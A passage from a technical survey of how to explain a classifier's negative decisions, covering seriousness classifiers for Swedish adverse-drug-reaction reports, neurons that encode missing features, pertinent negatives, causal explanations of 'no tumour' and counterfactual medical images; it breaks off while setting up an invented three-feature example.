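"Reaction not treated", a phrase the form generates from an answer, is a less clear-cut case. It is relevant evidence because a reaction that needed no treatment is less likely to have put someone in hospital, even though treatment is not one of the five criteria. But healthcare workers also report untreated reactions, and their reports hardly ever contain the phrase.

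Both classifiers also tended to treat "after", "day", "minute" and "sometimes" as evidence for "non-serious", and "year" and "suddenly" as evidence for "serious". Dürlich and colleagues link these words to reporting style. Healthcare workers write brief reports full of medical terms, while consumers often describe how a reaction affected their daily lives.

The word counts only partly support this explanation. Consumers wrote about 59% of the training text because their reports are longer. They account for 89% of the uses of "sometimes", which fits the explanation. But they account for only 47% of the uses of "minute", which counts as non-serious, and 69% of the uses of "suddenly", which counts as serious. "Suddenly" may count as serious simply because people use it to describe emergencies.

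The headings and time words were generally closer to neutral under expected gradients, possibly because many of the reference reports came from consumers and contained the same headings, whereas a row of placeholders contains none. The difference could also be noise, since the rankings from expected gradients agreed little even between near-identical classifiers.

Dürlich and colleagues then found that recall was over 20% lower for consumers' reports than for healthcare workers' reports with all four classifiers. The headings could contribute to this gap. If a heading lowers the score of every consumer report, a serious one needs stronger signs of seriousness to reach the threshold.

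Precision, the share of flagged reports that are serious, was also 10% to 20% lower for consumers. The headings alone do not explain this, because lower scores should also mean fewer false alarms. Both results would make sense if consumers' reports were less often serious. The heading would then be a mark of the non-serious class by Chang and colleagues' definition, since it would occur more often in non-serious reports than in serious ones. However, Dürlich and colleagues do not give the share of serious reports in each group. They also did not rerun the classifiers without the headings, which would have shown how much of the gap is due to the headings.

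### What the non-serious label records

What non-serious reports have in common depends partly on how they get this label. Assessors can upgrade a report but should not downgrade one, a rule that Dürlich and colleagues trace to the European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module VI* (2017). Let $R$ mean that the reporter marked the report as serious and $A$ that the assessor found a criterion that holds. Then

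$$\text{serious} = R \lor A \qquad\qquad \text{non-serious} = \neg R \land \neg A$$

A report counts as serious if either person judges it serious, so it is non-serious only when both judge it non-serious. The definition of seriousness applies the same "any or all" rule to medical outcomes.

The rule causes errors of a particular kind. If a reporter ticks the box for a hospital stay by mistake, the report goes into the training data as serious, even if the text only describes a sore arm. Dürlich and colleagues suspected such errors when they found few clear patterns in the misclassified reports. They asked one assessor to relabel all 345 development reports that SweDeClin-BERT and GPT-SW3 had both misclassified, using only the text that the classifiers had seen:

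| Original label | Prediction of both classifiers | Reports | Non-serious after relabelling | Serious after relabelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious | Non-serious | 277 | 65% | 33% |
| Non-serious | Serious | 68 | 53% | 44% |

The assessor could not decide in seven cases. Among the reports originally labelled "serious", the assessor sided with the classifiers about twice as often as with the label. About 180 reports changed from serious to non-serious, or 16% of the serious reports in the development set. The real proportion of wrong "serious" labels may be higher, because the assessor did not check reports where at least one of the two classifiers agreed with the original label. But some of the changed labels may have been correct, since other parts of the form or an attachment could mention a serious outcome that the text leaves out.

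As a result, the classifiers learned partly to predict whether a reporter would tick a box. If consumers and healthcare workers fill in the form differently, any feature that indicates who the reporter is can help with this prediction. It would then be reasonable for a classifier to use a heading from the consumer form to predict the label, even though the heading would be a poor predictor of what happened to the patient.

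Dürlich and colleagues report that all four classifiers scored higher with the corrected labels. The scores of SweDeClin-BERT and GPT-SW3 were bound to rise, because the assessor looked only at reports that both had got wrong, so every changed label turned an error into a correct prediction. The gap between consumers and healthcare workers remained, so mistakes in these 345 labels do not account for it.

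### Units that respond to something missing

A heading is a present feature that counts towards the negative class. A network can also produce a high score because something is missing. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, studied this in image classifiers. A neural network consists of many units, each of which computes a number, its activation, from the activations of earlier units. Let $z(x, C)$ be the activation of a unit for an image $x$, where $C$ is 1 if the image contains a certain concept, such as a dog's snout, and 0 if it does not. The unit encodes the absence of the concept in the context of $x$ if

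$$z(x, 1) < z(x, 0)$$

In other words, adding the concept lowers the activation.

Two weights are enough to build such a unit. Suppose that an earlier unit with activation $h$ detects the word "hospital", and that another with activation $g$ responds to ordinary text of any kind. A new unit computes

$$z = \max(0,\; w_1 g - w_2 h)$$

with both $w_1$ and $w_2$ greater than 0. If both weights are 1, a report with ordinary text but no "hospital" gives $g = 1$, $h = 0$ and $z = 1$. Adding "hospital" makes $h = 1$ and reduces $z$ to 0. The negative weight makes the unit sensitive to the missing word, but the unit also needs the positive weight, because otherwise it would never become active. Hesse and colleagues point out that a constant bias, or an average over the previous layer, can do the same job as $g$. With a constant bias, the unit is active by default.

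An attribution method can easily misrepresent this unit. With a baseline where $g$ and $h$ are both 0, the method attributes the entire activation of 1 to $g$, which is ordinary text, and none of it to the missing word. This is arithmetically correct, but a reader who sees ordinary words highlighted might conclude that they are typical of non-serious reports.

The definition of encoded absence is very broad. Hesse and colleagues count any family of inputs with a shared effect on a unit as a concept, whether or not people have a name for it, and almost any unit with a negative incoming weight will have some input that lowers its activation. It is therefore not surprising that encoded absence exists. The strength of the effect and whether it changes decisions matter more.

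### The green pixel

Hesse and colleagues trained a very small network to decide whether an image contains a green pixel. Each image had 8 to 12 pixels in shades of red, blue or both on a black background, and half also had one green pixel. Both classes had the same range of other pixels, so only the absence of a green pixel distinguished the negative class.

The network had two layers and no biases. In the first layer, one unit learned to respond to green and another to red and blue. The output layer had one logit for "green" and one for "no green". The "no green" logit had a positive weight for the red and blue pixels and a negative weight for the green one, as in the construction with two weights. On average, the "no green" logit was 0.22 for images without a green pixel, and adding a green pixel lowered it to −0.11.

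Integrated gradients attributed the "no green" output to the red and blue pixels. These pixels did raise the logit, because a network without biases can only get a positive score from something in the image. But they are equally common in both classes, so a feature can receive positive attribution for the negative class without carrying any information about the class.

The "green" logit similarly had a negative weight for the red and blue pixels, so by the definition it encoded their absence, even though their absence never indicated anything. The two logits' weights had opposite signs and different sizes.

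### Why two logits need not mirror each other

Sizes can differ because the probabilities usually depend only on the difference between the logits. With $z_1$ as the logit for the positive class and $z_0$ as the logit for the negative class, the usual formula is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(z_1 - z_0)}}$$

Adding the same function of the input to both logits leaves $p$ unchanged, so training on the probabilities doesn't determine the sum of the logits. Integrated gradients are additive, which gives

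$$\mathrm{IG}_i(z_1) + \mathrm{IG}_i(z_0) = \mathrm{IG}_i(z_1 + z_0)$$

The attributions for the two logits are equal in size and opposite in sign only if the right-hand side is 0 for every feature, and the formula for $p$ does not require that. Some training methods instead compare each logit with its own label, which pushes the logits in opposite directions but does not make them exact opposites.

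Suppose that three networks differ only in how the word "hospital" changes their logits:

| Network | Change in the "serious" logit | Change in the "non-serious" logit | Change in the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +2.0 | −0.5 | +2.5 |
| B | +0.5 | −2.0 | +2.5 |
| C | +3.0 | +0.5 | +2.5 |

Networks A, B and C give the same probabilities for every report, but the "non-serious" logit encodes the absence of "hospital" weakly in A, strongly in B and not at all in C. Whether a raw logit encodes an absence therefore depends partly on how the network happens to split the evidence between its two outputs. The difference between the logits does not depend on that split.

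If Dürlich and colleagues explained the raw "serious" logit, the symmetry they relied on may therefore not be exact.

### Explaining a class on cases from the other class

Attribution methods ordinarily explain the score of an input's own class. Images in the "no green" class contain no green pixel, so their explanations cannot highlight the green pixel, the feature that matters most. Hesse and colleagues propose non-target attribution, which explains the score of one class using inputs from another. In images with a green pixel, that pixel has a strongly negative attribution for the "no green" logit, which shows that it counts against the class.

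On the Swedish reports, the method would explain the "non-serious" score of serious reports. Words such as "ambulance" should have negative attributions, because their presence lowers that score. If one output always falls by exactly as much as the other rises, these attributions are the ordinary explanations of the serious reports with their signs reversed. The method provides new numbers only when the outputs are not linked in this way.

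Non-target attribution also explains the class in general rather than a particular case. It might show that "ambulance" lowers the non-serious score wherever it occurs, but not that the word's absence decided how the report about the sore arm was classified. Hesse and colleagues add that attributions can be noisy, so a negative value does not prove that a network encodes an absence. They therefore checked their results by adding the missing concept to images and measuring the change.

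### Adding patches to photographs

To see whether larger networks encode absences, Hesse and colleagues used three well-known classifiers trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. For each unit in the last layer before the output, they took the 100 photographs that activated it most. They then pasted a square of 48 by 48 pixels from another photograph into a random corner. The square was either chosen at random, or one that strongly activated the unit, or one that activated it as little as possible. These are the average activations afterwards:

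| Network | Nothing added | Random square | Least activating square | Most activating square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 2.98 | 2.68 | 0.94 | 3.88 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| ViT-B/16 | −0.14 | −0.18 | −0.24 | −0.17 |

The least activating squares lowered the activations much more than random ones did, so simply covering a corner of the photograph does not explain the effect. The difference was statistically significant for all 512 units in VGG19, 2,036 of 2,048 in ResNet-50 and 615 of 768 in ViT-B/16. Because the definition is so broad, the size of the drop is more informative than the high counts.

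Units that were important for one breed of dog often responded negatively to features of similar breeds. One that helped identify Border Collies, for instance, was suppressed by features of Leonbergers. Hesse and colleagues suggest that absences are especially useful for telling similar classes apart, but they base this on a few hand-selected examples.

Hesse and colleagues also tested the effect on ResNet-50's decisions. They took photographs that it had classified correctly and pasted around the border eight of the squares that least activated the most important unit for each photograph. This changed the prediction in 84% of cases, compared with 8% for random squares. But a square that shows part of another animal also adds evidence for that animal. When they prevented any unit from becoming more active than it was before the pasting, the figures fell to 8.2% and 3.5%. Most of the original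 effect therefore came from new evidence for other classes. Suppression alone had a real but much smaller effect, though using only one unit per photograph may have underestimated it.

### Skin lesions with coloured patches

The skin-lesion experiment is closest to the Swedish case, because it has two classes and a misleading feature in the negative one. In a public collection of skin images, coloured patches often appear next to benign lesions, so a classifier can learn to treat a patch as a sign that a lesion is benign. Hesse and colleagues reproduced this problem by adding an artificial patch to every benign training image and to none of the malignant ones. The training set had 1,168 images and the validation set 524, with equal numbers from both classes.

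They compared three ways of training. The first used no correction. The second, "presence debiasing", added a penalty if the patch received a large attribution, positive or negative, in the benign logit. The third, "presence+absence debiasing", also penalised its attribution in the malignant logit, which is a non-target attribution because the images with patches were all benign. A reference model learned from images without any artificial patches. The table gives the proportion of correct predictions, averaged over five training runs:

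| Training | Benign, with patch | Benign, no patch | Malignant, no patch | Malignant, with patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 1.00 | 0.04 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Presence debiasing | 0.96 | 0.66 | 0.88 | 0.17 |
| Presence+absence debiasing | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.43 |
| Reference without patches | not tested | 0.84 | 0.77 | not tested |

Without a correction, the model classified almost every lesion with a patch as benign and almost every lesion without one as malignant. Benign lesions are medically the negative class, but the model recognised them by the presence of a patch and treated "malignant" as the default. This is a counterexample to the third premise of the argument from absence, which holds that a classifier predicts the negative class only because it has found no signs of the positive one.

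Presence debiasing raised average accuracy on images without patches from 0.51 to 0.77, close to the reference model's 0.81. When Hesse and colleagues reversed the association and put patches only on the malignant images, average accuracy was 0.41. The model still misclassified most malignant lesions with a patch, because the patch lowered its malignant logit. Although it no longer relied on the patch's presence to recognise benign lesions, it still relied on the patch's absence to recognise malignant ones.

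This is possible because the model has a separate logit for each class. The decision depends on which logit is larger, so a patch can make "benign" more likely either by raising the benign logit or by lowering the malignant one. The penalty applied only to the benign logit, so the model could still use the patch to lower the malignant one. If Hesse and colleagues had penalised the attribution of the difference between the logits, a single penalty would have covered both effects.

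Penalising both logits raised accuracy to 0.81 on images without patches, the same as the reference model, and to 0.59 when the association was reversed. Hesse and colleagues conclude that this removes the bias. That seems too optimistic, since adding a patch still reduced the model's accuracy on malignant lesions from 0.88 to 0.43. They did not test the reference model on images with patches, so we don't know how much of this drop would occur in a model trained without them. They also chose the strength of the penalties by testing on unbiased images, which may not be available in practice.

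In a further experiment, only half of the training images followed the biased pattern. All three training methods then had an accuracy between 0.82 and 0.83 on images without patches. With the association reversed, accuracy was 0.41 without a correction, 0.46 with presence debiasing and 0.64 with both penalties. A normal test set would not have revealed these differences. Using both penalties also worked better in the full experiment with a vision transformer, but the advantage over presence debiasing was small (0.60 versus 0.56 with the association reversed).

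### Marks that come from the data

The coloured patch and the heading from the consumer form are both present features that count towards the negative class, and neither is medically relevant. A classifier can therefore use features that are present to recognise a class defined by an absence. Such features may often be spurious, because the members of a complement class need not share anything medical, and what they do share can easily come from how people collected the data. But some benign lesions, such as seborrhoeic keratosis, have genuine marks, and "reaction not treated" is at least partly genuine too.

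The evidence is stronger for the patch than for the headings. Hesse and colleagues planted the patch themselves, so they could measure the effect of adding or removing it. However, they tested only images, and their experiment shows what a network can learn from a strong artificial signal. The headings occurred in real reports, but the evidence for their effect is limited to attributions from one method, applied to two classifiers that Dürlich and colleagues trained once each.

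Researchers could run a similar experiment on the Swedish reports by deleting "first reaction after medication" from consumers' reports, inserting it into reports from healthcare workers, and counting how many predictions change. If few do, the lower recall on consumers' reports must have another cause, such as their vocabulary or the way they fill in the form.

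## What an explanation of a negative decision can say

If a classifier relies on a heading from the reporting form, an explanation of a non-serious prediction can highlight that heading. The task is harder when the text contains no such feature, as in "sore arm for two days". An explanation can then take four main forms. It can state that the classifier found no positive evidence, name a missing feature that would have changed the decision, rule out the most likely positive findings one by one, or show an altered version of the case that the classifier would put in the other class. Most research on these options concerns medical images, and some of it does not apply to text.

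### Reporting that nothing was found

The simplest explanation is that the classifier found too little evidence for the positive class, or none. This fairly describes models that default to the negative class, such as the malware detectors without negative weights.

However, methods that highlight parts of an image are not well suited to showing that a model found nothing, because they usually highlight something anyway. *Towards Trust of Explainable AI in Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* (2023) applied two such methods to thyroid images in which a model had detected no nodules (lumps in the gland). One method highlighted the area around the corner of the image, and the other highlighted the border. The paper interprets this as a sign that the model did not focus on anything inside the image. A doctor who did not know this might reasonably think the highlights marked a problem at the border.

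A bigger problem is that the paper describes the same pattern for images without nodules and for images in which the model had missed one. A missed nodule is the error that doctors most need to catch, and an explanation that looks the same in both cases can't help them find it.

"Nothing found" is less informative the more often the classifier misses something. Nearly one in five of the Swedish classifiers' non-serious predictions did not match the label, and an assessor would read the same "no signs of seriousness found" for these as for the correct ones. This explanation would also be wrong whenever the classifier had relied on a heading.

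### The many-absences problem

A more informative explanation has to name something that is missing, but a report about a sore arm leaves out indefinitely many things, including hospitals, deaths and volcanoes. *Contrastive Explanation and the Many Absences Problem* (Lavelle, Botterill and Lock, 2012) discusses how to decide which absences belong in an explanation. Suppose that some milk went off because Clover forgot to put it back in the fridge. The milk would also have stayed fresh if the Queen had put it back, but nobody would accept her omission as the explanation.

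Asking whether the missing thing would have changed the outcome therefore counts too many absences as causes. The philosopher David Lewis accepted all such absences as causes and thought that most of them are just not worth mentioning. One of his examples is that we are alive now because there is no nerve gas in the air. Another approach is to require that the absence also be unexpected, which would count Clover's omission as a cause but not the Queen's. Lavelle and colleagues object that people use normal expectations only as a default, when nobody has asked a more unusual question.

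The problem is smaller for a classifier than for milk, because mentioning a volcano would probably not change the prediction. But it remains, because many of the assessors' filter terms could make the report about the sore arm look serious.

Lavelle and colleagues base their solution on the philosopher Peter Lipton's contrastive account, in which an explanation answers the question "why this rather than that?". Lipton calls what happened the fact and the alternative the foil. His Difference Condition requires an explanation to cite a cause of the fact that has no counterpart in the case of the foil. If Neil got food poisoning and Mary did not, a dish they both ate cannot explain the difference, but a dish that only Neil ate might.

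Lipton's version of the condition requires something that was present in the case of the fact. Lavelle and colleagues adjust the contrastive account so that an absence can also make the difference. If Mary washed her hands before the meal and Neil did not, his omission might explain why their outcomes differed. The Queen's failure to put this milk away does not explain why it went off while the milk next door stayed fresh, because she didn't put that milk away either.

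For a non-serious report, the obvious foil is "serious", but this covers 31 combinations of the five criteria. Lipton used the term "global contrast" for a contrast between the fact and everything else, and suggested citing the difference that separates the fact from as many of the alternatives as possible. By analogy, an explanation of a non-serious prediction could start with the feature that the report lacks and most of the serious ones have. An assessor who has seen the word "hospital" in a report will usually have a narrower question: why does this not count as a hospital stay? The answer might be that the hospital sent the patient home. If the software has no information about the assessor's question, it has to assume a foil.

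Philosophers also disagree about whether absences can cause anything, although Reiss (2019) observes in *Causal Explanation Is All There Is to Causation* that science treats absent factors as if they could. Lavelle and colleagues try to stay neutral. The dispute matters less for classifiers, because anyone can add the missing feature and measure how the output changes. Hesse and colleagues found units in image classifiers that encode an absence, and these units respond to such additions whichever view of causation is right.

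### Pertinent negatives

In *Explanations based on the Missing*, Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues (2018) choose among absent features by looking for the smallest addition that would change the classification. They call the features in that addition "pertinent negatives", a term from medicine and criminology. In their example, a patient with a cough, a cold and a fever, but no sputum or chills, most likely has flu rather than pneumonia, and the pertinent negatives are sputum and chills. The method also finds pertinent positives, a smallest set of present features that would be enough on their own for the same classification.

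Let $x_0$ be the input and $\delta$ the addition. The method searches for the $\delta$ that minimises

$$c \cdot f(x_0, \delta) + \lambda\lVert\delta\rVert_1 + \lVert\delta\rVert_2^2 + \gamma\,\big\lVert x_0 + \delta - \mathrm{AE}(x_0 + \delta)\big\rVert_2^2$$

The constants $c$, $\lambda$ and $\gamma$ weight the terms. The function $f$ is the score of the original class minus the highest score of any other class, so it falls as the addition moves the input towards another class, and it stops falling once that class leads by a chosen margin. The next two terms penalise large additions, and the first of these also keeps most features unchanged. In the last term, AE is an autoencoder, a network trained to compress typical inputs and reconstruct them. It reconstructs unusual inputs badly, so the term discourages unrealistic additions. Dhurandhar and colleagues omit this term when they have no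 good autoencoder.

Suppose, for example, a classifier starts from a logit of −2 and adds 3 if the report contains "hospital", 4 for "died", 1.5 for "ambulance" and 1 for "drip". The report about the sore arm contains none of these words, so its logit stays at −2, a probability of 0.12. Adding "hospital" raises the logit to 1 and the probability to 0.73, which changes the classification. Adding "ambulance" and "drip" together would also change it, but neither is enough alone. "Hospital" and "died" are each enough alone, so both are smallest possible additions, but the method returns only one of them.

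An absent feature that supports a prediction differs from a present feature with a negative attribution. In the report about the patient whom the hospital sent home, the word "hospital" is present and counts against the non-serious prediction. In the report about the sore arm, the absence of "hospital" supports that prediction. Dhurandhar and colleagues think that people who ask why a model made a decision mainly want the evidence in its favour, which includes such absences.

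They first tested the method on handwritten digits, with a network that was 99.4% accurate. For an image of a 3, the pertinent negative was a short horizontal line at the top that would have turned it into a 5. For a 4, it was the line that would have made it a 9. The autoencoder made these missing strokes more pronounced and easier to recognise.

The second experiment used invoices that a company's staff had labelled as low, medium or high risk. The features were events with a clear meaning, such as whether the company had registered the vendor. These are three of the examples:

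| Predicted risk | Features of the invoice | Pertinent negatives |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Unusually high spending with this vendor, registered vendor, business identification number | Vendor in a high-risk country |
| Medium | Registered vendor, risky type of goods, high-risk country | Vendor on a list of forbidden parties |
| High | Unusually high spending with this vendor, risky type of goods, poor rating on a financial index, only a PO box | Registered vendor, business identification number |

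The high-risk invoice lacks two reassuring features, so pertinent negatives can help to explain a positive decision as well.

Experts judged the explanations of 45 invoices, 15 from each risk level. They accepted the pertinent negatives in 94.7% of cases and the pertinent positives in 90.3%. For two ordinary attribution methods, they accepted the features that supported the prediction in 86.6% and 88.2% of cases. With 45 invoices, the difference between 88.2% and 90.3% is about one invoice. The pertinent negatives could not be compared with anything, since neither of the other methods produces them. The experts judged only whether an explanation suited the classification, so the experiment did not test whether explanations helped them spot wrong classifications.

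A third experiment is closer to the Swedish task, because the network sorted people into two classes, autistic and typical, from scans of brain activity. Dhurandhar and colleagues examined five people whom it classified as typical, and for all five the pertinent negatives were connections in the brain's visual network. This agrees with earlier findings that these connections are stronger in autistic people. However, the network was right only about 61% of the time, with classes of almost equal size, so it had learned little that an explanation could describe.

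In all three experiments, adding the pertinent negatives changed the classification every time. This result is less impressive than it seems, because the method selects pertinent negatives only from additions already found to change the classification.

The method also depends on what counts as "absent". For images of white digits on a black background, Dhurandhar and colleagues treat a black pixel as no signal, so adding a feature means making a pixel brighter. For colour images, they suggest using the most prominent pixel value as "no signal". Treating black as no signal works for the digits, but in other images a dark area can be the important finding. When a lung collapses, for example, air collects around it and appears dark on an X-ray. A search that can only brighten pixels could not identify this dark area as the finding missing from a healthy chest. Black baselines have a similar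 problem, because black pixels can never receive any credit.

Missing words are easier to identify in a text, but a word on its own means little. "I was taken to hospital" and "I never needed a hospital" both add "hospital". The method's search for pertinent negatives also only adds words, so it would miss the best explanation for some reports. If a report says that the hospital sent the patient home, that statement matters most, and removing it could change the prediction.

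Even a perfect pertinent negative leaves the explanation incomplete when the positive class has several criteria. A non-serious reaction must meet none of the five criteria, but the search may return just one of them. "Non-serious because there was no hospital stay" is true in the sense that a stay would have made the reaction serious, but someone who never went to hospital could still have died. Listing every pertinent negative would solve this, but the list would be long. Dhurandhar and colleagues expect that users would find such lists overwhelming when the classes are very different, and think the method is most useful for similar classes such as flu and pneumonia.

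### Ruling out a tumour

In *Explaining Image Classifiers*, Chockler and Halpern (2024) require more of an explanation. Their definition comes from the theory of actual causality, which concerns the causes of a particular outcome, such as a particular forest fire, rather than general laws about fires. They apply it to a classifier that labels brain scans "tumour" or "no tumour".

An explanation is a set of pixels with their values in the scan. It also depends on which images we consider possible. For the output "no tumour", the definition has three parts:

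- Sufficiency: if we give these pixels the same values in any of the possible images, the classifier outputs "no tumour".
- Necessity: in every possible image with these pixel values and the output "no tumour", at least one of the pixels belongs to a group whose change would produce the output "tumour". The group must not contain any superfluous pixels.
- Minimality: no smaller part of the set meets the first two conditions.

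Chockler and Halpern's election example shows what sufficiency adds. Three voters can each vote for a candidate or abstain, and one vote is enough to win. If the candidate wins, a single vote is an explanation because it guarantees the win whatever the others do. Under the same definition, a loss is explained only by all three abstentions together, since a single abstention doesn't guarantee it. A pertinent negative, by contrast, could be any one of the missing votes.

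Requiring the first two conditions always to hold is too strict for real images, so Chockler and Halpern also allow partial explanations and measure their quality with two probabilities. $\alpha$ is the probability that the necessity condition holds in images with these pixel values and a negative output, and $\beta$ is the probability that giving the pixels these values leads to the output "no tumour".

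This relaxation creates a problem if tumours are rare. Suppose one scan in 1,000 shows a tumour, and take a single pixel from a healthy scan. Giving this pixel the same value in other images will hardly ever change their classification, so about 99.9% of them will still be classified as "no tumour", which makes $\beta$ about 0.999. The pixel can also pass the necessity test, because it could have been part of a tumour if it and its neighbours had had different values. By these measures, one arbitrary pixel is an excellent explanation of why the scan shows no tumour.

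Chockler and Halpern keep the definition and change the images that it considers. They take the probabilities from scans of patients whom doctors suspect of having a tumour, and require both $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to be very close to 1. Suppose that 30% of these scans show a tumour and that the classifier is always right. Every tumour is at one of four sites, which account for 50%, 30%, 15% and 5% of the tumours. Ruling out a site means giving its pixels values that are incompatible with a tumour there:

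| Included in the explanation | Probability of "no tumour" ($\beta$) |
|---|---|
| One arbitrary pixel | about 0.70 |
| The most common site | 0.85 |
| The two most common sites | 0.94 |
| The three most common sites | 0.985 |
| All four sites | 1 |

If we require $\beta$ to be at least 0.99, the explanation has to cover all four sites. At 0.9, two sites are enough, and at 0.7, a single pixel is enough again. Both parts of the repair are therefore necessary. The threshold has to be well above the proportion of negative results among the images considered, because any feature can reach that proportion without explaining anything.

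The same problem arises with the Swedish reports. KB-BERT, one of the Swedish classifiers, labelled about 76% of the test reports as non-serious. If we measured sufficiency on these reports, the word "and" would have a $\beta$ of roughly 0.76, because inserting it into a report should rarely change the prediction.

Chockler and Halpern compare their explanations with those of a radiologist, who might justify "no tumour" to a colleague by pointing to the most suspicious regions and explaining why each is harmless. Their definition can give this kind of explanation in two ways. One is to lower $\beta$, which leaves only the most likely tumour sites in the explanation, as in the table. The other is to consider only images in which the unsuspicious regions are white or some other neutral colour. In each region that remains, the sufficiency condition corresponds to the radiologist's claim that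 these pixels cannot be part of a tumour. The necessity condition identifies pixels that would have to be different if there were a tumour.

This is a good answer to the many-absences problem, because it includes as many absences as it takes to reach a stated level of certainty, starting with the most likely ones. But the definition does not determine this level or the set of images. Someone has to choose them, as with the reference cases for expected gradients, and different choices lead to different explanations of the same scan.

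If doctors know how small a tumour can be, a simpler explanation is possible. Chockler and Halpern suggest a "net" of pixels that cannot be part of a tumour, spaced more closely than the size of the smallest tumour. For example, if every tumour fills at least a 20-by-20-pixel square, a net with a pixel every 16 in each direction leaves no room for a tumour. In a 256-by-256-pixel image, this net uses 256 pixels instead of all 65,536. They acknowledge that a net may be a less natural explanation. The net also assumes that a single pixel's value can rule out a tumour at that point, which may not be true of a real classifier.

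An exact search for explanations that meet the definition would take too long, so existing tools rank the pixels by importance and add them one at a time until they have enough for an explanation. A tumour can appear anywhere in the brain, so according to Chockler and Halpern there is no obvious way to rank the pixels for "no tumour". In 2024 they wrote that no existing tool could explain an absence.

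Text poses a further difficulty because it can omit relevant facts. A scan shows every part of the brain, so a healthy region provides visible evidence that it contains no tumour, but the report about the sore arm doesn't mention disability or birth defects. If we treated each word in the vocabulary as a feature that is either present or absent, an explanation could list "hospital", "died" and many other words as absent. This would correctly describe a classifier that depends on these words. But it would be weaker evidence that the reaction was non-serious than the radiologist's explanation is that there is no tumour, because a patient can leave out a hospital stay.

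### Preparing the explanation in advance

*Explaining Negative Classifications of AI Models in Tumor Diagnosis* (Kelly, Chockler and Blake, 2025) presents an algorithm for explanations of absence, implemented in a tool called nito. Kelly and colleagues point out that a doctor can describe typical tumour features that are absent from a scan, whereas existing tools can only highlight what is in the image.

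Nito does most of its computation in advance, using the model and a dataset to compute a template. When the model classifies a new scan as negative, nito only has to project this template onto the scan. It treats the model as a black box, using only its outputs, so it also works with commercial models.

According to ReX's *Background information*, the algorithm uses explanations from ReX, a tool that finds small parts of an image that are enough for its classification. ReX divides an image into four parts, covers them in every possible combination, usually with zeros, and checks which combinations leave the classification unchanged. It then divides the useful parts into smaller ones and repeats the test, starting many times from different random divisions. Pixels that often appear in successful combinations rank highest, and ReX adds pixels in order of rank until they are sufficient on their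 own.

Preparing a template solves the problem of the missing ranking, because the negative scan no longer has to show which places matter. But since the template is fixed before the model sees the scan, it can show which areas are relevant to this model in general but cannot by itself reveal that the model overlooked a tumour in one of them. Kelly, Chockler and Blake demonstrate nito on several medical datasets with solid tumours and discuss where their implementation departs from the theoretical definition. Extending nito to other kinds of images is harder, because a template presumably needs the same position to have a similar meaning in every image. Free-text reports also lack such fixed positions.

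### Changing the image until the decision changes

A counterfactual explanation shows how a case would have to differ for the classifier to change its decision. For a negative scan, this can be an image that looks as much like the original as possible but that the classifier labels "tumour". The change can remove or alter features as well as add them, whereas a pertinent negative involves only additions.

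In *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026) use counterfactual images because they think sufficient explanations are less informative about negative decisions. Tools such as ReX cover parts of an image to locate a tumour, which makes little sense if the model has not found one. A sufficient explanation is a smallest set of pixels that keeps the classification the same when everything else is covered. If the model already outputs "no tumour" for a completely covered image, that set is empty and the explanation reports nothing. Pertinent positives have the same problem when a model classifies an empty input as negative.

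Adding a necessity condition doesn't help much. ReX can also look for complete explanations, which must be sufficient for the classification and must change it when covered. But covering healthy tissue with zeros will not normally change a model's classification to tumour.

Their method therefore uses ReX only on positive images, and transfers what it finds to the negative one:

1. In preparation, ReX explains all the positive images in a reference set.
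2. For a new negative image, the algorithm finds the most similar positive image.
3. It collects the pixel values in that image's explanation and uses the middle of the explanation as the location for the change. A doctor can choose a different location.
4. It places a small rectangle there and moves each pixel inside it slightly towards the nearest of the collected values.
5. If the classification stays the same, it makes the change stronger and then tries a larger rectangle.
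6. Once the classifier's output is positive, it smooths the outline and returns the image. If every attempt fails, it returns nothing.

Earlier methods usually train a second network to generate the altered image. Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues object that the result may then reflect what this network has learned about typical images, and not how the classifier works. They compared their method with two such generators on all the images that existing classifiers had labelled negative, including those where the classifier had missed a tumour. An attempt succeeded if it changed the classification and stayed within a set distance of the original. These are the results for the version that takes its pixel values from complete explanations:

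| | Brain scans | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|
| Images classified as negative | 560 | 277 |
| Success rate | 85% | 67% |
| Distance limit, LPIPS | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| Distance limit, SSIM | 0.20 | 0.21 |

LPIPS approximates how different two images look to people, and SSIM compares their structure. At these limits, the method succeeded more often than its competitors on both datasets. The skin lesions were harder, with a lower success rate despite an LPIPS limit almost twice as high. When larger changes were allowed, both generators overtook the method on the skin lesions, but often by altering the image substantially.

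One of the generators, GANterfactual, also turned different originals into very similar images. Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues take this as evidence that the generator had learned a shortcut that works for almost any image. An image made this way does little to explain why the classifier gave a negative result for a particular patient.

The success rate shows only that the method finds small changes that alter the classifier's decision. People have long known that tiny, meaningless changes can mislead image classifiers. A method that made such changes could do very well on this test and would explain nothing to a doctor. Taking the pixel values from explanations of positive images makes meaningless changes less likely but does not rule them out. Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues do not see this as a failure, because their aim is to examine the classifier. If a small change that looks nothing like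 a disease is enough for a positive result, that shows the classifier is unreliable.

The altered image therefore explains the classifier better than it explains the patient's health. It shows one change, at one location, that would have led to a positive result, and does not rule out a tumour elsewhere. The location also determines which of the many absences the doctor sees. By default, the location depends on which positive image is most similar, so it may not be the region that worries the doctor.

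An equivalent for the report about the sore arm would be a version that ends with "and I spent the night in hospital". If the classifier then predicted "serious", an assessor would know that it can recognise a hospital stay. If deleting only the heading "first reaction after medication" changed the prediction, that would reveal a fault in the classifier.

Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues leave the question of whether clinicians find the altered images useful to future work. A good test would include incorrect negative decisions and measure whether the explanations help people notice them.

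## One report explained from several baselines

Attribution methods can give a missing word a share of the prediction directly, without the search for absent features that pertinent negatives and altered images require. An invented classifier with three features is enough to show how much the baseline can change the explanation of a single report.

Each feature is 1 if the report contains it and 0 if it does not. The features are the word "hospitalised", the word "fainted" and a heading from the consumer form. The logit for "serious" is

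$$z = -2 + 3\,(\text{hospitalised}) + 2\,(\text{fainted}) - 1\,(\text{heading})$$

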